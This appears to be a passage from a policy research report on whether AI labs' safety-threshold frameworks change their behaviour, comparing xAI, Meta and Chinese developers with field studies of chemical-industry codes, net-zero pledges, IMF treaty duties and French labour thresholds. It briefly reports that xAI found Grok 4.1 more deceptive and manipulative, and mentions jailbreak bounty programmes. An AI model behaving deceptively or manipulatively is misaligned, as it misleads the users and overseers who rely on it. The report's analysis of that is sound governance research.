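xAI has published more than Magic, and nearly every document arrived close to an outside deadline.

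| Date | What xAI did | Outside event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Published a draft framework with specific thresholds | Paris summit |
| July 2025 | Released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds | |
| 20 August 2025 | Published a framework without those thresholds | EU rules took effect on 2 August |
| 17 November 2025 | Published test results for Grok 4.1 | |
| 30 December 2025 | Revised the framework | SB 53 took effect on 1 January |

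xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code, so a legal motive for the August framework is plausible. Law and summit dates explain the timing of the documents much better than the distance to any threshold.

xAI reported test results for Grok 4.1 on biology and chemistry knowledge, troubleshooting of laboratory protocols, cyberattacks, deception and sycophancy. It found the model roughly level with its predecessor on biology, and more deceptive and manipulative. But it assigned no risk level to the results and reported no tests of automated AI research. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that nothing in xAI's framework connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Without such a connection, a test result has no consequences, so the company has no reason to prepare for a bad one or to avoid it.

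One of xAI's safeguards does not depend on a trigger and would apply equally to a much weaker model. The framework names five steps in making biological or chemical weapons, and xAI's models must not give substantial help with any of them.

xAI's most unusual act of openness had nothing to do with thresholds. In February and May 2025, unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions led it first to censor political content and then to make racially charged statements. After the May incident, xAI began publishing the instructions, which only Anthropic among the other eight companies also does. Public embarrassment is the obvious explanation. xAI promised regular updates, but the Institute found none after December 2025. xAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes the behaviour of its models and covers only conventional security problems, as any internet company's might.

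The Institute gave xAI a failing grade overall, down from a D six months earlier. It used the August 2025 framework and seems to have missed the December revision. That probably made little difference to the grade, but it shows how easily an outside scorer can miss an update.

### Meta at its own threshold

At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues credited Meta with internal and external red-teaming but not with covering all the risk areas in the White House commitments. By June 2026, sixteen months after its first framework, Meta had published a long safety report on its Muse Spark model, with tests of laboratory troubleshooting, automated scientific work, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta ran some of these tests on a version of the model without its usual refusals.

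Meta concluded that Muse Spark would reach its "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Eight outside organisations helped test the model or plan the testing. Although Meta is behind the leading developers, it did better than OpenAI, one of the leaders, on the timing of outside testing. Meta's outside testers finished before it gave the model to its staff at large, whereas OpenAI's finished only after broad internal use.

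SB 53 explains part of this, since it requires Meta to summarise its assessments and the role of outside testers, but it does not require a developer to hire any. The EU code explains less, because Meta declined to sign it. Some of the Institute's reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle, which could fully explain Meta's behaviour even if the framework had no effect. The direct incentive is also consistent with this behaviour, since Meta introduced the safeguards with the model that needed them. Meta's case is therefore better evidence of what a company does on reaching its threshold than of what it does far below it.

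Payments to outsiders for finding weapons-related jailbreaks show a similar pattern. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI ran a two-month programme in 2026 with a top prize of $25,000. Both companies already had weapons safeguards in force. According to the Institute's evidence sheet, Meta's programme covers only privacy and security, although the Institute praises Meta in the summary of the same index for bounties on catastrophic risks. If the sheet is right, reaching the threshold was not enough to make Meta pay for this kind of test.

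### Companies that did not sign at Seoul

DeepSeek and Alibaba have no published thresholds, but they and Z.ai signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024, whose ongoing duties include strengthening the assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Eighteen months later, the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability assessment from any of the three. The September 2023 White House commitments had a similar outcome among the companies behind the frontier. Both sets of commitments were vague, and neither set up a way to check compliance.

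DeepSeek is also a poor example of a developer far below the thresholds. Magic chose DeepSeek's V4 Pro as the model to match, and the Institute kept DeepSeek in the index because it continues to work on more advanced systems. DeepSeek has no commitment, but that doesn't mean its models are far from dangerous. Because it releases its weights, it can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so it would have to test for weapons risk before release.

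Alibaba does somewhat more, with safety staff both in the team that builds its Qwen models and in its general security team. It also disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Reviewers gave it a C− for its handling of harms from current products, compared with a D− for DeepSeek and Meta and an F for xAI. The likeliest reason for the difference between Alibaba and DeepSeek seems to be that Alibaba sells cloud computing to businesses, which have good reason to want models that behave predictably. National rules don't explain the difference, since they apply to both companies.

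Z.ai allows a slightly better comparison because it works under the same national rules as DeepSeek and Alibaba and signed the same Chinese commitments but, unlike them, also signed at Seoul. It was the only one of the three to answer the Institute's survey, and the reviewers found it more transparent than its Chinese peers, but its dangerous-capability testing was no better. At most, the Seoul signature is associated here with a willingness to talk to foreign researchers, which Z.ai may well have had before it signed.

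## Field studies of pledges and thresholds outside AI

About a dozen AI developers have published frameworks, and nobody measured their conduct before they signed. Researchers studying pollution, climate pledges and treaties have had more data, often on hundreds of signatories and on similar companies or countries that never signed. But most of these pledges apply from the first day or by a fixed date, so they resemble standing duties more than promises that take effect only when a condition is met. The French rule in the table below is conditional, but it is a law, not a pledge.

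| Setting | When the duty applies | Main penalty | Outside measurement | Number covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, a US chemical-industry code, before 2002 | From joining | None in practice | Good, because the law requires emissions reports | 130–160 firms in the main study |
| Corporate climate targets | By a date the company chooses | Bad publicity, if anyone notices | Partial, with many figures from the companies | Over a thousand companies |
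| IMF rule against currency restrictions | From acceptance | Loss of reputation | Good | Over a hundred states |
| French labour rules | On reaching 50 employees | Legal | Good, though firms report their own headcount | Every firm of that size |
| AI threshold commitments | When a developer finds that a model has reached the threshold, or cannot rule it out | Loss of reputation, with fines under some new laws | Poor | About a dozen developers |

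### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of over a hundred management practices that every member had to adopt. Companies chose their own pollution targets and could in principle satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment. When King and Lenox (2000) examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

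King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996, using 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. The law required these plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and judged each plant against others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more for their size and branch.

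Dirty firms tend to improve faster, so King and Lenox adjusted for starting emissions. With that adjustment, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they also adjusted for each firm's fixed characteristics, the estimated difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. This stricter test used little data because it depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

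They also checked whether the annual rate of improvement changed once the programme began. The figures below, calculated from their estimates, show this change in percentage points a year.

| Type of estimate | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Firms, adjusted for fixed characteristics | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, adjusted for fixed characteristics | +19.3 | +10.7 |

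King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster than before. Their firm-level estimates support this, but their plant-level estimates suggest that members did speed up, though by less than non-members. One explanation they offer is that Responsible Care drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the pledge affected non-members most. But the study doesn't include another industry for comparison, and stricter air-pollution rules or the new public emissions data could also have caused the improvement.

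Selection could bias such comparisons in either direction. The programme would look worse than it was if firms joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, and better if they had already planned reductions. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this with *instrumental variables*, factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Any difference in Louisiana emissions associated with the pressure in New Jersey is therefore evidence about the effect of membership.

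Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent non-member plant. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to three to four years of average reductions. The draft, which used fewer plants, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some calculations. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version found that members reduced pollution more than non-members on average.

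The method would give a misleading estimate if Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, because pollution in Louisiana would then rise for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. The method also measures members only relative to non-members, so if the programme put pressure on non-members to improve, as King and Lenox suggest, part of the 15.9% gap is a public benefit counted against the programme.

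Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents. An explosion is expensive for the plant's owner, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. The code may have worked best when it helped firms do what was already in their interest. If so, an AI developer's commitment might do more to secure its model weights, whose theft would hurt the developer, than to strengthen safeguards that mainly protect the public.

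AI frameworks share Responsible Care's main weaknesses, since each company writes much of its own standard and judges its own progress. They lack its best feature for researchers, because members and non-members of Responsible Care were measured in the same way under the law. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which King and Lenox describe as a more successful case of self-regulation, is a closer match in the number of companies. It covers a small industry and is backed by a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later named outside pressure and impartial checks as features of effective programmes. AI commitments in 2023 had little of either. The European AI Office's new powers bring them a little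 closer to the nuclear model.

### Net zero promises for mid-century

A company that promises net zero emissions by 2050 has a deadline further off than almost any AI developer's threshold. In *Corporate Net Zero Targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) asked whether such promises change what companies do in the first few years. Among nearly 2,000 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries, the number with a net zero target rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024.

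To reduce selection bias, the study matched companies that made the promise with companies that had not yet made it but were similar in size, region, industry, emissions and quality of climate management. The matched sample contained 960 companies. The study then compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called *difference-in-differences*. This method removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it fails if they would have diverged even without the promise.

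Emissions did not change significantly after the promise. The estimates were mostly negative, especially two to four years later, but too imprecise to distinguish a modest reduction from none. Emissions fell more clearly in a separate set of about 200 very large emitters, but this is weaker evidence because the two groups being compared were not matched and their emissions were already following different trends three years before the promise.

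Management changed more than emissions did. Dietz and Hastreiter scored companies on 13 practices, giving more weight to those that few companies had adopted. Companies with a target improved significantly in the first two years, mainly in strategic planning, but they had begun to improve the year before they announced the target. The target may have formalised a decision the company had already made, or managers may have started work early to have something to announce. In the second case, the target did cause the early improvement, and a simple before-and-after comparison would understate its effect.

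Companies without a target caught up with those that had one on basic practices, such as disclosing their emissions and making a board member responsible for climate policy, but not on harder ones, such as setting an internal price on carbon. A norm seems to have led all companies to adopt the basic practices, which also made the targets look less effective.

In the main data, only the companies that made their pledges in 2020 clearly reduced their emissions. They had more time to do so than companies that pledged later, but they may also have cared more about reducing emissions, and Dietz and Hastreiter cannot separate the two explanations. The same doubt applies to the evidence from Anthropic.

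The direct incentive probably explains little of the change in management. With the numbers from the illustrative model above, being ready for a trigger 25 years away is worth about $230. A large, stable company would discount the future less. If it gave the promise a 95% chance of surviving each year and valued a dollar next year at 95 cents, being ready would be worth about $35 million. That is still a small sum for a major oil or steel company, so signalling, norms or real concern are more likely explanations. The year 2050 will also arrive whatever the company does, whereas an AI developer may never reach its threshold and can influence when it does.

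### Nearer targets, and who sets them

*Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) studies an earlier wave of targets, many due within about five to ten years. It covers 17,385 listed companies from 2011 to 2019. Of these, 1,957 had reported a target to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate disclosures, and 455 had joined a stricter scheme, the Science Based Targets initiative.

Within an industry, companies with lower emissions were more likely to commit, and a company became less likely to commit as its own emissions rose. This is roughly the reverse of Responsible Care, whose members were dirtier than their peers. Dietz and Hastreiter, whose sample consists mostly of heavy emitters, found that higher emitters in a sector were slightly more likely to promise net zero. Researchers therefore can't assume that selection runs in one direction and correct for it in advance. In AI, the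 developers that signed first had some of the most capable models and probably the most staff working on safety, so the bias could go either way.

Bolton and Kacperczyk compared each committed company with one of similar market value in the same industry. The committed companies reduced their direct emissions more over the following year, but after three years the difference had largely disappeared. One possible reason is that companies announce targets when they already plan to cut emissions. For example, a company that plans to close a dirty plant next year has a good reason to announce a target now, and its emissions will fall whether or not it does.

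The draft also contains the most direct field evidence on distance to a target. A company's emissions were higher the next year when its furthest target date was later, after adjusting for the company's fixed characteristics and the size of the promised reduction. However, companies choose their own dates, and a company that expects its emissions to grow would naturally choose a later date. Between 2011 and 2019, the average promised reduction in direct emissions grew from 18.5% to about 30%, but the time allowed for the furthest target rose from roughly five years to more than eleven, so the promises required a smaller reduction per year.

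Companies also tended to measure their reductions from a year of unusually high emissions, and the heaviest emitters did this most. An AI developer could do something similar when choosing the reference model or past rate of progress that defines a threshold.

These targets seem to have spread to companies that had not set one, since a company was more likely to commit if more of its industry had done so the year before. Total emissions grew slightly more slowly in years when more companies committed, but with only seven years of data, this is very weak evidence that the spread of targets reduced emissions. The version of *Firm Commitments* published in *Management Science* in 2026 also describes the effect on overall emissions as small.

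A pledge can also affect companies that did not make it. *Carbon Emissions and the Bank Lending Channel* (2024) examined banks that made climate commitments between 2015 and 2018, and the companies that borrowed from them. The banks lent less to high emitters, but those companies' emissions did not fall. An investor or cloud provider could put similar pressure on a careless AI developer, but this result suggests that the developer might shrink or find other funding without becoming more careful.

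### When the targets fell due

A study in *Nature Climate Change* examined the 2020 emissions targets of more than 1,000 companies and found that companies had stopped mentioning over 30% of the targets, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The Finnish airline Finnair, for example, did not mention its target in its financial statements when 2020 came. It had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

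NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* reports that 400 companies missed or abandoned their targets. More than 300 of these must have let the target disappear, so fewer than 100 missed a target that was still on record. The other companies, about 60%, met their targets, but the pandemic reduced emissions in 2020 and may have helped them do so. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the targets changed anything.

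If companies typically set these targets five years ahead, dropping 30% of them by the deadline works out to about 7% a year, close to the rate at which AI developers have removed clauses from their safety frameworks. But a yearly average is misleading if companies mostly drop a target when it falls due, as Finnair seems to have done.

Climate targets have public deadlines, so researchers know when to check whether they were met. An AI threshold has no date, and outsiders may not know that a developer has reached one unless the developer tells them.

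### Do treaties constrain or screen?

Political scientists have argued about the same problem with treaties. States generally comply with the treaties they sign, but they may sign mainly those they already intend to follow. The best-known dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that accepting this duty changed how governments behaved.

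Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that a fair test must account for everything that leads a state to sign, including factors researchers cannot directly observe. For instance, a government privately determined to keep its economy open would be more likely both to accept Article VIII and to comply with it. Using a statistical model that tried to account for such hidden factors, von Stein found that the treaty mostly screened for states already inclined to comply and did little to constrain them.

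Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a problem but disputed von Stein's conclusion. A treaty can both screen and constrain states, so evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint. They also objected that von Stein's method made strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed and could give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. In their view, selection explained little of the difference between the two estimates.

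Suppose 40 of 100 AI companies are careful, and 90% of those test their models for dangerous abilities, compared with 20% of the other 60. Suppose also that signing a commitment doesn't change whether a company tests. If exactly the careful companies sign, the testing rate will be 70 percentage points higher among signatories than non-signatories, even though the commitment had no effect.

Now suppose that ten careless companies also sign, and that signing raises their chance of testing from 20% to 60%. Four more companies now test because of the commitment, but the share of signatories that test falls to 84%, and the gap between signatories and other companies narrows to 64 points. The commitment can therefore have a larger effect even when the gap is smaller.

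Article VIII carries no stronger sanction than most AI commitments, and in both cases reputation is the main incentive to comply. Unlike those commitments, it applies as soon as a government accepts it, and the IMF records who complies. Even with data on over a hundred countries, the two sides could not agree, because the answer depended on assumptions about unmeasured factors. A dozen AI developers are far too few for either method. Private evidence about what each company planned before it signed would be more useful than a better statistical model.

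### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour rules, such as the duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff, begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The law covers every firm, so the usual problem of firms choosing whether to be bound does not arise. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used these rules to study how a duty that begins at a threshold affects firms that have not yet reached it.

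The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases, but French data from 1995 to 2007 show more firms than that pattern predicts just below 50 employees and fewer just above. Based on an economic model fitted to these data, the rules that begin at 50 employees cost firms an estimated equivalent of about a 2.3% tax on labour.

In the model, a firm that would ideally have 52 employees loses little by stopping at 49, while one that would ideally have 200 accepts the rules and keeps growing, and one that would have ten ignores them. The direct incentive therefore changes conduct below the threshold only among firms close to it, and they respond by avoiding the threshold. The study does not measure whether growing firms also prepare for the rules in advance, so it covers only half of what a threshold commitment might do.

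Leading AI developers probably resemble the French firm that would have 200 employees, because a much stronger model is worth more to them than the safeguards cost. A smaller developer whose customers are satisfied with its current models might be more willing to stop just short of the threshold. But an AI developer may lose its customers if it doesn't improve its models for a year, whereas a French firm can stay at 49 employees for decades.

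An AI developer can also avoid its threshold without limiting its models, by using weak tests or rewriting the commitment. French firms cannot rewrite the law, but they reported their own headcounts, so some that appeared to stop at 49 employees may have underreported.
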